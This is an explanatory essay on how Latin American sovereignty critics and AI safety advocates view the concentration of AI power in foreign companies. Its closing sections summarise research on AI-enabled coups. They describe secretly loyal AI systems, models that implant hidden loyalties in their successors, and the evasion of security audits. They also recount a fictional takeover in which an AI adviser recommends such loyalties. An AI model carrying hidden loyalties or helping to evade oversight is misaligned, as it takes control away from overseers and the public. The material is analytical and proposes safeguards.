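# Concentrated power in foreign AI companies: where Latin American sovereignty critics and AI safety advocates agree and part

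## Who controls frontier AI and what Latin America buys from them

A small number of companies build frontier models, the AI models that are among the most capable in existence at a given time. Most of these companies have their headquarters in the United States, some in China and none in Latin America. Governments, banks and other firms from Mexico to Argentina pay for access to these systems, roughly as they do for other software, and the systems usually run elsewhere. Training and running a frontier model takes chips and processing time, which together are called compute.

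Two groups that have seldom worked together worry about this arrangement. Sovereignty critics are Latin American scholars, movements and officials who object to the region's dependence on foreign technology companies. They want digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or people to decide how to build, run and govern the digital systems it relies on. Safety advocates work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. They complain, among other things, that the same companies are racing, with each cutting precautions because it fears that a rival will finish first.

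Both groups object to power concentration, a process that lets a few people, firms, states or AI systems decide for everyone else without effective checks. Whether they mean the same process depends partly on who sells what to whom.

### The supply chain

Developers train frontier models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia dominates the market for them. *Mercados en formación* (Paredes, 2026), a study by an economist who has worked at Mexico's competition authority, cites a 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 92% of the GPU market, with AMD and Intel marginal. That estimate is old for this industry. Nvidia now faces a challenge from another American giant, Google, which has a growing business in AI chips of its own design. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) cites reports that this business could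 bring in $75 billion of sales in 2027.

Few Latin American organisations buy such chips in quantity, and a ministry in Asunción or a retailer in Quito will probably never deal with Nvidia. The regional AI index is an annual comparison by Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and the UN's economic commission for the region (ECLAC). The computing clusters covered in its 2026 edition had 17,330 GPUs, according to La Tercera's *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (2026). Brazil had 87.7% of them. Five countries outside the region that the index also examined (Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore) have on average about 29 times as many GPUs per inhabitant as Latin America and the Caribbean.

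It will rent instead, which brings in the second link, data centres and the cloud. A cloud company owns the buildings and servers and rents out storage, processing time, databases and, increasingly, ready-made AI tools in small units. In Paredes's account, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and China's Alibaba dominate this business, while smaller local providers survive in niches. Business Standard reports that Amazon's cloud division took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Google's took in $30.7 billion.

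Such contracts can be very valuable to public bodies. In the full text of *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026) include among the success stories an account of how Amazon's cloud kept the courts of the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul working after a catastrophic flood. Amazon's cloud division and Google are thanked in the same volume as key allies in its preparation, which is a reason for some care with the word "success" but hardly a reason to doubt that the courts needed the help. The case also shows the dependence, since a state's justice system relied on a foreign company's infrastructure to get through an emergency.

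Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico all have substantial data-centre industries, but a data centre on local soil can still be under foreign control. One in São Paulo may belong to a company in Seattle, and the US government can give that company orders.

Frontier models make up the third link. Paredes names Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as dominant, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen from China. His market shares date from 2024, and he adds that the order at the top changes constantly. In one ranking based on users' judgements, a Google model replaced an OpenAI model in first place within a couple of months in late 2025, with only marginal differences between the leaders. So the market is both concentrated and fiercely competitive. Sovereignty critics tend to focus on the concentration, while safety advocates who talk about racing also have the competition in mind.

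A customer can use a model in two ways. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, the developer sells access but keeps the model on servers it controls, so the customer never holds a copy. For example, a bank that wants an automatic assistant for its clients typically pays for an API, an interface through which the bank's software sends each question to the model and receives an answer.

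Customers can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set during training, and run the model without the developer's permission. Paredes gives DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as examples. He also warns that some models with public weights have licences that restrict commercial use, modification or redistribution, including several versions of Meta's Llama.

A company that downloads a model no longer depends on a model supplier, but it still depends on whoever provides the hardware to run it. Paredes estimates that a small model with three billion parameters can run on a personal computer with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. A large one needs several high-end GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or a rented cluster. A bank in Bogotá could replace its American model supplier by downloading a large Chinese model, but still depend on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud to run it.

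Applications come last. They are what most people in the region see, such as the chatbot on a phone, the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's office programs, and the summaries that Google's Gemini writes above search results. A ministry or firm usually buys them as subscriptions per employee or as a feature of software it already has. Local companies have their best chance here. Soto and colleagues find that 15 of the 19 countries in the 2025 index do well at developing applications, far more than do well at research or advanced computing. But a local product may be little more than an interface to a foreign model. If a ministry hires a domestic firm to build a chatbot for citizens, the contract names that firm as the supplier even if the answers come through an API from a company in California.

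Business use is still modest. In the 2026 index, 27.6% of the region's large companies use AI, against 12.8% of medium-sized and 6.8% of small ones, according to ABC Color's *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026). La Tercera puts the shares in the five comparison countries at 66%, 41% and 24%. Dependence on foreign AI is therefore partly a forecast, since most Latin American firms have not yet built anything around these systems that would be hard to undo. Governments could still influence what the firms adopt, but money for doing so is scarce. Although 85% of the countries in the index have a national AI strategy in force or in preparation, only Brazil and Colombia have explicitly assigned a budget to theirs.

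### How concentrated the industry is

Capital spending gives the most current measure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. The companies' guidance for all of 2026 totals $720–740 billion. Business Standard gives a slightly lower figure for the quarter, $207 billion, and a slightly higher one for the year. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

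Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative free cash flow in the quarter, and investors took about $900 billion off the market value of the four companies in a day. Competing at the frontier now costs more than some of the most profitable companies in history can pay out of earnings. That makes it hard for anyone else to enter the market, whether or not these figures are a sign that the boom will end badly. The English summary of the *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly $200 million of public investment in data centres across Latin America in 2025, about a thousandth of what the four companies spent in one quarter.

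Latin America accounted for 1.56% of world AI spending in 2023 but about 6.3% of world output, so its share of spending was roughly a quarter of its share of output. These much-quoted percentages come from Jung and Katz (2025), *Impacto económico de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, a study for ECLAC that uses data from the market-research firm IDC. The region spent $2.6 billion, compared with $76.1 billion in the United States. It was not catching up, either. Its spending grew by only 7.3% between 2019 and 2023, and fell in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Peru.

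The regional index estimates that Latin America accounts for 1.12% of world AI investment, compared with 6.6% of world output and 8.8% of world population. This figure, which appears in a passage about AI start-ups, covers investment, while Jung and Katz's 1.56% covers purchases of servers for hosting AI models, AI applications and platforms, AI tools from cloud providers and other software. If Latin American ministries and banks tripled their subscriptions to American models, the 1.56% would rise and the region would depend more on foreign companies. An increase in investment could mean that the region owned more of what it used.

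Latin America and the Caribbean account for 14% of the world's visits to AI services and 11% of its internet users, according to an ECLAC estimate reported in RedCLARA's *Latin America and the Caribbean accelerate the adoption of artificial intelligence*. Soto and colleagues put the region's share of generative-AI app downloads at 15–20%, the third-highest of any region. Much of the sovereignty critics' complaint is that the region uses AI heavily but owns little of it, though this heavy use also shows that a great many people find the foreign products worth using.

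UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, reports in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) that 100 companies accounted for 40% of the world's business research and development in 2022. That figure covers research of every kind, but press reports, such as Diario Digital's *La concentración de poder amenaza el desarrollo inclusivo de la inteligencia artificial*, often present it as the companies' share of corporate AI research. Software and computer services made up 24% of the top hundred's research spending, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology 23%, and the car industry 17%. A more relevant UNCTAD figure is that the United States accounts for more than 80% of corporate research spending in software and computer services, the industry that does most AI development.

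### What "Northern" means, and where China fits

Critics in the region often call the suppliers "Northern", after the old division of the world economy into a rich North and a poor South. In frontier AI, "Northern" mainly means American. Germany and Japan are also Northern, but their large corporate research budgets go into cars, and Paredes's list of dominant model developers includes no European or Japanese company.

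The label fits Chinese companies badly. UNCTAD classes China as a developing country, yet about 13% of the hundred largest corporate research investors are based there, up from 2% a decade earlier, and no other developing country has any. The gap with the United States is narrowing. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, compared corporate research in nine advanced sectors, adjusting for the size of each economy, and found that American firms led Chinese firms in eight of them in 2014 but had lost the lead in four of those by 2024.

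Chinese developers matter to Latin American buyers mainly through their open-weight models. Paredes argues that open models keep the market contestable, meaning that new companies can still enter and established ones still face competition. If so, prices and terms should be better than the number of dominant firms would suggest. A customer who has downloaded the weights can also keep using them even if the developer stops cooperating. A sovereignty critic can accept all of this, and agree that two foreign suppliers are better than one, but remain dissatisfied because the buyer has no more say over how the next model is built and still depends on the same foreign developers for new versions.

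### Three kinds of power

"Power" has been doing a lot of work so far, and it covers at least three relationships.

One kind of power is a company's power over its customers. A supplier can raise its prices, change its terms, retire a model or refuse service, and how much this matters depends on how hard it is for the customer to leave. Leaving is much harder for a court system with years of records in one company's cloud than for a clerk with a chatbot subscription, who can switch in an afternoon. Most of the sovereignty critics' evidence concerns this kind of power, including the evidence on what Brazilian public bodies pay for foreign technology.

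States also have power over the companies in their jurisdiction. American export rules forbid even Nvidia, despite its market dominance, to sell the most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies, though those companies can still use the chips' computing power remotely (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). Latin American governments can regulate what foreign companies do on their territory and can refuse to buy from them, but they cannot give a frontier developer orders in the way its home government can. A customer may find it hard to tell this power from the previous one, because losing access, as with the suspension of two models in June 2026, leaves the customer in much the same position whoever made the decision.

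The remaining relationship is between AI systems and people. When a bank uses a model to screen loan applications and the model turns someone down, the bank is still exercising its own power over its customers, even if the applicant feels that a machine decided. The bank chose the model, can inspect the result and can overrule it. AI systems have power of their own only to the extent that nobody can overrule them, or that people rely on them so heavily that in practice nobody does. Safety advocates fear this outcome, and we can learn very little from the spending figures about how likely it is, because even if twenty countries shared frontier AI equally, they could still produce a system that none of them controlled.

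## The sovereignty critics' case against dependence on foreign AI companies

Sovereignty critics can make their case without assuming that any foreign company means harm. At its strongest, the argument has four steps:

1. Essential functions of the state and the economy come to run on foreign systems.
2. The longer they run there, the more it costs to move them.
3. Meanwhile fees, data and knowledge flow to the supplier, so an alternative at home gets harder to build.
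4. A customer that cannot leave has to accept whatever terms the supplier, or the supplier's government, sets.

If all of this is true, a country could have excellent AI in every office and still have little digital sovereignty. *Alagados* (Noronha, 2026) calls such a country an "algorithmic colony", which supplies data, energy and cheap labour and imports the systems that classify people and make decisions. Noronha, an economist at Brazil's land-reform agency, thinks access is the wrong concern because everybody already has it. He accepts that no country can quickly build its own chips, clouds and models. He uses "sovereignty" to mean a relative and incomplete ability to decide about the parts that matter, which is a much easier position to defend than self-sufficiency.

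Most of the evidence comes from Brazil and concerns ordinary software and cloud services. Applying it to frontier models takes some extrapolation.

### What the Brazilian state buys

Critics most often cite a figure from *Contratos, Códigos e Controle* (Silva, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of São Paulo and the University of Brasília. The paper puts public purchases of foreign software, cloud services and security products at R$10.36 billion, or roughly $1.8 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025, though most people who quote the figure truncate it to R$10.35 billion. The federal government spent R$4.6 billion of this, the states R$3.7 billion and the municipalities R$2.0 billion.

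The total comes from the Painel de Preços, a government database of the prices public bodies pay. The researchers picked 26 standard service items, such as hosting, subscription software, systems integration and security, plus 17 items of software and security equipment, and added up the purchases. Services made up R$9.73 billion of the total. The tables cover thirteen months, from June to June inclusive, so the usual phrase "in one year" is slightly wrong. Without June 2024, the total is about R$9.3 billion.

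It is less clear how the researchers knew that the suppliers were foreign. They searched two contract databases for 113 terms connected with particular companies and products. But they selected entries from the price database by category, and their summary doesn't mention removing Brazilian suppliers. The total may therefore include a town that rents hosting from a company in Curitiba.

The contract databases gave a longer series, with at least R$23 billion between 2014 and mid-2025. More than three-quarters of that falls in the last two and a half years, after the researchers switched from one procurement portal to a newer one in 2023. For 2023, where both portals have data, the newer one shows R$8.9 billion and the older one R$1.7 billion, so the series is poor evidence of how fast the sums grew, though it is good evidence that they are large.

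Neither total measures AI spending. The study's categories include licences, cloud and security, but not AI. The office software and cloud contracts must include some AI spending, but the same categories also cover e-mail, databases and antivirus programs. Anyone who cites R$10 billion as Brazil's spending on foreign AI is misreading the study, and the actual amount can't be calculated from its tables.

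Contracts for Microsoft products come to R$3.27 billion on the older portal, and those for Oracle, Google and Red Hat each come to between R$0.9 billion and just over R$1 billion on the newer one. Red Hat earns its money supporting open-source software, so switching to open code does not by itself stop the payments abroad. Many of the contracts go through Brazilian resellers, which makes them hard to trace and means that some Brazilian firms profit from the dependence.

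Silva and colleagues calculate that the R$10.36 billion could have funded a university the size of Brasília's for four and a half years, and that the R$23 billion could have paid for 86 data centres. These comparisons give a sense of scale, but the state would still have needed software, and public data centres need staff, electricity and new machines every few years.

### The cost of leaving

There is less evidence that leaving is expensive, because none of these critics has estimated what a migration would cost. Silva and colleagues do show that purchases have continued. On the older portal, contracts for Microsoft products rose from R$28 million in 2017 to R$365 million in 2024, before adjusting for inflation, and reached R$1.65 billion in the first half of 2025. This pattern could reflect either lock-in or customer satisfaction.

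They also describe C3SL, a computing centre at the Federal University of Paraná that has developed free software for more than twenty years, and say that public buyers keep passing it over for foreign products. They attribute this largely to habit, saying that officials and technicians have come to regard foreign supply as normal and that many political leaders do not notice the problem. If so, ending the dependence may be easier than their argument implies, since a government could start by reconsidering its preference for foreign products.

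The 2025 Letter for Digital Sovereignty, printed in full in UOL's *Estado brasileiro gastou R$ 10 bi com Big Techs em 1 ano*, claims that rules made under earlier governments forbid universities and public bodies from buying their own infrastructure, which forces them to use foreign cloud services. The letter does not name the rules. If the claim is right, much of Brazil's dependence comes from federal decisions that a Brazilian government can reverse.

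A more technical kind of lock-in arises when a contract gives the customer no practical way to move its data and software to another provider. In Rede pela Soberania Digital's *Propostas para Soberania Digital* (2026), the coalition behind the Letter calls for a ban on such contracts. This step of the argument is probably weak today for a frontier model bought through an API, which a programmer can often replace fairly quickly, and stronger for one built into an office suite or cloud that the ministry already cannot leave.

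### Where data and knowledge go

Silva and colleagues ask readers to imagine the medical histories of millions of patients of Brazil's public health service stored on an American company's servers. Under the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can demand data from American companies even if the servers are in another country. The Letter claims that the law gives the US government unrestricted access to everything these companies store. This is an overstatement, because the authorities need a warrant or another legal order, and the company can contest it. But the weaker claim is enough for the critics' argument, since an American court would decide the matter and the Brazilian patient would probably never hear of it.

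Cecilia Rikap, an Argentine economist at University College London, has the most developed account of how a few companies come to control knowledge. In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) and later papers on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, she calls these companies intellectual monopolies, meaning that their power rests on lasting control over knowledge that other people help to produce.

In rough outline, a company starts with an advantage in data, computing capacity and skilled staff, and uses it to draw outsiders into its research through joint papers, grants and shared university appointments. Each partner works on a piece of the problem, while the company sees how the pieces fit together and has the means to turn them into a product. It then controls the product through patents, through secrecy or by keeping it on its own servers. Customers bring in more money and data, which the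 company uses to repeat the process.

Suppose a university laboratory in Campinas uses free processing time from a cloud company to develop a better way of recognising spoken Portuguese, then publishes its method. The company can combine that method with recordings from millions of users and put the result into its transcription service. The laboratory has neither the data nor the computers to do the same. Two years later, the university is paying to subscribe to the service. Nobody has stolen anything, and the researchers may be happy with the arrangement.

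Rikap extends the account to start-ups in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), arguing that a cloud company can steer a start-up without buying it. The cloud company takes a minority stake, and the start-up then spends much of the money on the investor's cloud and sells its model through the investor's marketplace. If she is right, the number of domestic AI companies is a poor measure of sovereignty, because a firm in São Paulo or Santiago that looks independent may have very little freedom to make its own decisions.

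Her evidence comes largely from maps of who publishes and patents with whom. The big American companies are near the centre of AI research and write papers with universities far more often than they share patents with them. This shows that the companies are well placed to use other people's work, but not quite that they control it, since competitors can read the published papers too.

The Chinese company DeepSeek appears to be an exception to dependence on American AI. When its app took off in January 2025, Nvidia lost about $593 billion of market value in one session, as investors wondered whether the American lead was as secure as they had thought. China's government treats dependence as a weakness to overcome, at considerable cost. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, tells this story in ALAI's *Pax Silica* (2026), an issue of a Latin American political magazine, and doubts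 that other countries could easily copy China's approach.

### Who sets the terms

Morozov argues that Washington used to pretend that American technology firms' dominance was simply a market outcome, and no longer does. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a three-tier scheme for rationing advanced chips, which would have capped sales to most countries. It withdrew the scheme in May, days before the main requirements were due to take effect. In July President Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete American AI packages that combine hardware, cloud services, models and applications. Morozov concludes that dependence itself is being sold.

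That seems too strong for the evidence. His most striking quotation, the Commerce Secretary's remark about getting developers "addicted" to American technology, is about China. The order promotes exports without threatening anyone, and a ministry in Lima can turn the package down. Still, a customer who takes all the layers from one country gives up the chance to replace them one at a time, and the withdrawn chip scheme was a plan to decide how much computing power other countries could have. Customers can also lose access to a frontier model, as happened when two were suspended in June 2026.

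Argentina may show what a host country gets from such arrangements. In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy signed a letter of intent to explore building a $25 billion data centre there with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. On Morozov's reading, Argentina would contribute land, energy and permits, while control over the models, the cloud and the rules would stay outside the country. The project is only at the letter-of-intent stage, so we do not yet know what terms Argentina could get.

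Brazil's fight with X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, suggests that a state can still set its own terms. In August 2024 the Supreme Court banned X for ignoring orders to suspend accounts that had encouraged right-wing extremists to riot and occupy government buildings. The *Carta Pública Contra o Ataque das Big Techs à Soberania Digital* (2024) presents the dispute as part of a wider effort by American companies to limit what sovereign countries can decide. X gave way within weeks, however. The court could shut off a social network because no hospital or tax office ran on it. Before doing the same to Microsoft, a judge would have to find out which courts could operate without it.

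Brazil's public sector spent about $1.8 billion on foreign software and services in thirteen months, if the study's total is right, while Amazon's and Google's cloud divisions together took in almost $77 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Brazil's suppliers could lose its business without much harm, but the Brazilian state could stop working if it lost their services overnight.

The 2026 election gave critics another grievance. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Workers' Party (PT) accused Meta of restricting content favourable to him, according to El Destape's *Regulación de las redes*. The electoral court ordered Meta and X to explain how they distributed political content, and said the material justified an investigation but did not yet prove the accusation. Meanwhile, Lula's campaign used a channel with more than 11 million users on WhatsApp, which Meta owns, to reach voters without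 commercial intermediaries.

### The network behind the Letter

The Letter for Digital Sovereignty came from the Rede pela Soberania Digital, a network of academics, free-software groups, unions and social movements. The network had published a manifesto in late 2023 that, according to Congresso em Foco, the general public did not notice. The network got more attention in July 2025, when it held a national meeting in Brasília while the White House was pressuring Brazil. The participants then wrote to Lula.

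The signatories credit Lula's government with a real effort, but complain that responsibility for digital policy is scattered across ministries and that officials rarely consult the movements that know the subject. Their most serious criticism is of Serpro and Dataprev, the state's own technology companies, which they say now act as surrogates for Big Tech by offering foreign cloud technology from Brazilian soil under the label of sovereignty. UOL reports that they asked Lula for a meeting, a joint task force and a national plan.

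In August 2026 the Rede pela Soberania Digital turned this protest into ten commitments for election candidates. It wants a published timetable for moving critical public data and services to public or national infrastructure, with progress measured by the share of such data under national control. It also wants independent audits of high-risk AI systems and fines proportional to a company's worldwide turnover. A national council would inspect public contracts and report every year on the state's technological dependence. The annual report deserves more attention than it has received, because it could finally separate AI spending from other software spending and show how much it would cost to leave foreign suppliers.

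The network took a shorter list of proposals to the government in November, after Lula's re-election. Pravda.ru, a Russian site and not an ideal source, reports that minister Guilherme Boulos received its representatives, who had the backing of more than 3,500 individuals, 160 organisations and 30 members of parliament. They asked for a transition group to start work before the new term begins in 2027. Their five proposals reportedly include a national plan, money for technology in universities, public purchasing that favours domestic development, investment in Brazilian AI and chips, and state control over rare-earth mining. Most of this fits the network's August document, but Pravda.ru is the only source for the items on chips and rare earths, which the document does not mention.

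### National capacity or popular sovereignty

Lula agrees with the network that Brazil should depend less on foreign suppliers, and his programme for 2027–2030 includes this goal. He tends to put the state at the centre. In an April interview in Barcelona, covered in Brasil 247's *Lula defende regulação das Big Techs, soberania nacional*, he defended platform regulation and the state's leading role in development.

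Lula has been less consistent about what a Brazilian AI is for. On 11 August 2026, after meeting twelve ministers and a group of experts, he said that Brazil was ready to compete with itself in AI and not with China or the United States, according to the newspaper Meia Hora. On 25 September he told business leaders that Brazil could compete with the Americans and the Chinese and only had to want to. Veja's *Lula defende IA brasileira para sair de disputa entre EUA e China* also quotes him as wanting a Brazilian data centre and a Brazilian AI so that he need not choose between the two powers.

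These are very different goals. A government could reasonably pay for a modest model that handles Brazilian law and Brazilian Portuguese well, and LatamGPT and SoberanIA are attempts at roughly that. Matching the frontier would mean competing with companies that spent over $200 billion in a quarter, and Lula's talk of investing heavily in education falls far short of explaining how Brazil would do it.

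Rafael Grohmann, a media scholar at the University of Toronto who studies workers' technology in Latin America, objects to framing the issue as states against Big Tech. In *Sovereignty*, Grohmann (2026) argues that this framing hides who holds power inside a country and who benefits from the technology. He traces the idea of technological sovereignty to the dependency theories of the 1970s, which were about class as well as nations, and complains that the idea has returned without the politics.

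Sovereignty has also become a product. Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet and Meta have launched digital-sovereignty programmes, which Grohmann describes as "sovereignty as a service". A company installs a cloud on a government's territory and tells the government that it is now sovereign, but the company still owns the cloud. The Letter's signatories say much the same about Serpro and Dataprev. Two years earlier, *Por políticas de economia digital solidária* (Grohmann, 2024) had been hopeful about Dataprev, as a public company that could provide infrastructure for cooperatives. These two judgements suggest that public ownership is a weak guarantee of sovereignty, since a public company can either build its own systems or resell other people's.

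Grohmann's alternative is popular sovereignty, which in this debate means control of technology by workers, communities and movements rather than the state. His main example is Brazil's Homeless Workers' Movement (MTST), which created a technology sector after the far right won the 2018 election. Its members built Contrate Quem Luta, a service for hiring the movement's activists as builders or domestic workers, and they teach programming in poor suburbs, sometimes without computers. Grohmann prefers federations such as CoopCycle, in which European delivery cooperatives share one app and its costs, to having every city build its own app. In his 2024 article he asked the government for credit, training and public infrastructure to support such groups, and criticised it for relying too heavily on regulation.

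Some people in Lula's own party lean the same way. A party note, PT (2025), calls for free and federated networks and for public infrastructure under social control, so the disagreement is not simply between the government and its critics.

None of these projects could replace a frontier model, and Grohmann does not claim otherwise. He calls them prototypes and objects when academics and journalists judge them as failed businesses. His objection is fair to a young cooperative with no money, but it makes his position hard to test because he does not indicate what would count as failure. His position holds up better as a criticism of Lula's plans, because the same algorithm could still set a delivery worker's pay if Brazil had its own model.

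### If the state takes control

If Brazil moved its data and AI into national hands, the new owner might be a ministry inclined towards surveillance or a few well-connected companies. Opponents of the sovereignty movement can base this objection on the movement's own account of Brazilian history, because the Letter's signatories blame the rules that favour foreign clouds on governments they regard as products of a coup. A national cloud that Lula builds would one day pass to his opponents, possibly to people the signatories would trust even less than Google. A foreign company can also sometimes refuse a government more easily than a state-owned one can. When X ignored Brazilian court orders, critics called it an attack on sovereignty, but many of them might have welcomed the same refusal under a dictatorship.

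The Rede pela Soberania Digital writes that digital sovereignty without popular participation is "apenas troca de dono" (only a change of owner). It wants a moratorium on police use of facial recognition until legal safeguards exist, because the technology's errors disproportionately affect Black people. It also wants a legal ban on using biometric data for mass surveillance. Other groups also combine digital sovereignty with limits on surveillance. TNOnline's *Mais de 60 organizações da sociedade civil fazem propostas para ambiente digital* reports that in October 2026 a coalition of 64 organisations asked for open, auditable national AI models, safeguards on surveillance technology and protection for encrypted messages.

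Noronha's version of the reply is harsher. He accuses local elites of profiting as brokers of dependence and using AI to discipline the poor, and he warns that state planning, public purchasing and national models would not by themselves emancipate anyone. If they ignored what poor, Indigenous and rural communities know, they would at best produce a cheaper and perhaps more efficient local form of the old domination.

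All this answers the charge of naivety, but it does not remove the danger, because most of the safeguards would have to come from the state they are supposed to restrain. The network wants a council that can inspect contracts, twice-yearly public hearings and written replies to civil society within 60 days. An unwilling government could ignore all of these unless the courts or congress stepped in. So the case for leaving foreign suppliers depends partly on a country's own checks on government. It is stronger in a country with independent courts and a data-protection authority that can impose fines than in one where the president can put a relative in charge of the data centre.

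### Catastrophe

Silva and colleagues do not discuss catastrophic risk from AI in their summary, nor does Grohmann in his 2026 interview. The network does not mention it in its ten commitments, and its 2025 Letter does not mention AI at all. These omissions do not show that any of them are sceptical of the risk. A letter about cloud contracts, for example, has no particular reason to discuss whether humans could lose control of advanced AI.

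Silva and colleagues fear that officials will use systems like ChatGPT to write legal opinions or support administrative decisions. Such a system may discriminate or make systematic errors, and Brazil cannot inspect its code or inner workings to find out why. They attribute this mainly to foreign ownership, but ownership is only part of the cause. Developers themselves do not fully understand the inner workings of their models, and the same would be true of a model trained in Brasília.

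Sally Burch, a British-Ecuadorian journalist, is more alarmed. According to research she cites in ALAI, AI systems, as companies now design them, erode universities, law, journalism and democracy and could destroy them. She thinks the damage follows from the companies' business model and that better rules are necessary but will not be enough to change course. The threat she describes comes from people using AI to manipulate and control others, with the companies and their allies in government firmly in charge of the systems.

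## The AI safety case against concentrated power

The threat Burch describes comes from people who keep firm control of AI and use it against everyone else. Safety advocates are better known for worrying about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, but some also worry about AI that does what its owner wants.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do so.

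They count this as a catastrophe partly because it might be permanent. Dictators die and their followers desert them, but AI systems could continue pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely. Solving misalignment would not remove the danger, because AI that reliably obeys would give a coup leader reliable followers. If developers fail to solve it and don't notice, a coup might succeed, and the AI systems might then take power from its leader.

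All of this concerns AI that does not exist yet. The report assumes systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. It also gives a rough estimate of how many AI workers one company could run. Based on a projection from the research group Epoch AI, the largest AI company could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, by 2030. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40% utilisation, these would perform roughly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers at once.

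The paper treats the top of that range as more plausible. The range spans a factor of ten thousand, which makes it a weak forecast, and much depends on whether its condition is met. The argument would still hold at the bottom of the range, because a million expert workers who never sleep and all answer to one person would be new.

### When nobody can refuse an order

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, civil servants to carry out his orders, and a broad workforce to keep the economy going. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but militaries in mature democracies rarely even attempt one. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI systems replace the soldiers, this restraint disappears unless somebody builds it into those systems.

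This could happen without anyone plotting it. In many countries the head of state is formally the head of the armed forces, so "obey the president" sounds like a sensible specification for a military robot. Specifying when the robot should disobey is much harder. It could refuse illegal orders, but in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal, and the robot may not have enough information to judge. A general who fears that a rival army will automate first has a strong reason to postpone the problem. The whole army would not have to be automated either, because in the past a few battalions have been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening.

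A leader could also use AI to concentrate power without any robots. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have AI examine every opponent's tax returns line by line while leaving his friends alone. He could also replace officials who might leak or delay his plans, including those at bodies meant to restrain him, such as an electoral commission. Strikes would lose their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as is the case with some governments funded by oil. Here the argument comes close to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, which can happen without a coup.

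### Hidden loyalties and private access

When an AI system openly obeys one person, others can at least object. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where a system appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else.

Some AI safety advocates think it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system today. Researchers have trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception is basic and easy to discover, and the work takes enough people that somebody would probably notice. This changes once AI systems do most of the research at an AI company. The chief executive could then ask them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, without involving a human engineer who might talk. That generation could do the same to its successor, and so on until the company sells a system to the army. The army's inspectors might have weaker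 AI tools than the company and be looking for a loyalty introduced years before the sale.

Private access to the best AI makes it easier to concentrate power. If everyone had equally good AI, people could keep one another in check, but the authors expect access to narrow. Rising costs will drive some companies out, and the first company to automate its own research may get far ahead of the rest. Inside the leading company, fewer employees will need the strongest models once AI does the research, while executives can demand versions without restrictions. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If progress speeds up, those months could give insiders a far bigger advantage than they do now.

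### Project Prometheus

The report combines these dangers in a fictional example. In 2030 the US government merges all frontier AI development into one programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. He builds an AI system that can improve itself and gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As he gets close to building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), he fears that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Security tests don't detect this, because no outside organisation has AI that is capable enough. Soon the military is using drones, tanks and communication networks that he secretly controls. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House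 and declares himself head of state.

Reeves does not set out to become a dictator. He thinks he is preventing something worse, and at each step he has a reason that a decent person might accept. This makes the story more believable than one about a villain and suggests why screening directors for ambition would be a poor defence.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that would get in his way at almost every stage:

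- Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee any single national project, and nobody inside it could take major decisions alone.
- Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get round security. They would log internal use and have people review the logs.
- Outside auditors would search models for hidden objectives, with access to their inner workings and training data and, ideally, to the code that trained them.
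- The military would buy from several suppliers that rely on different AI projects. No single person could command enough machines for a coup, and the machines would have off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement.

Some of the smaller measures do less than they seem to. One proposal is to take a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as training ends, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered it. This would reveal tampering with the finished model, but not the loyalty that Reeves puts in during training.

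### Objections

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could first remove the safeguards. The paper accepts that this might happen, but replies that a president cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on his own, that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and that many potential coup leaders are opportunists who would never try without an easy opportunity. The last reply seems the strongest, and it fits Reeves well.

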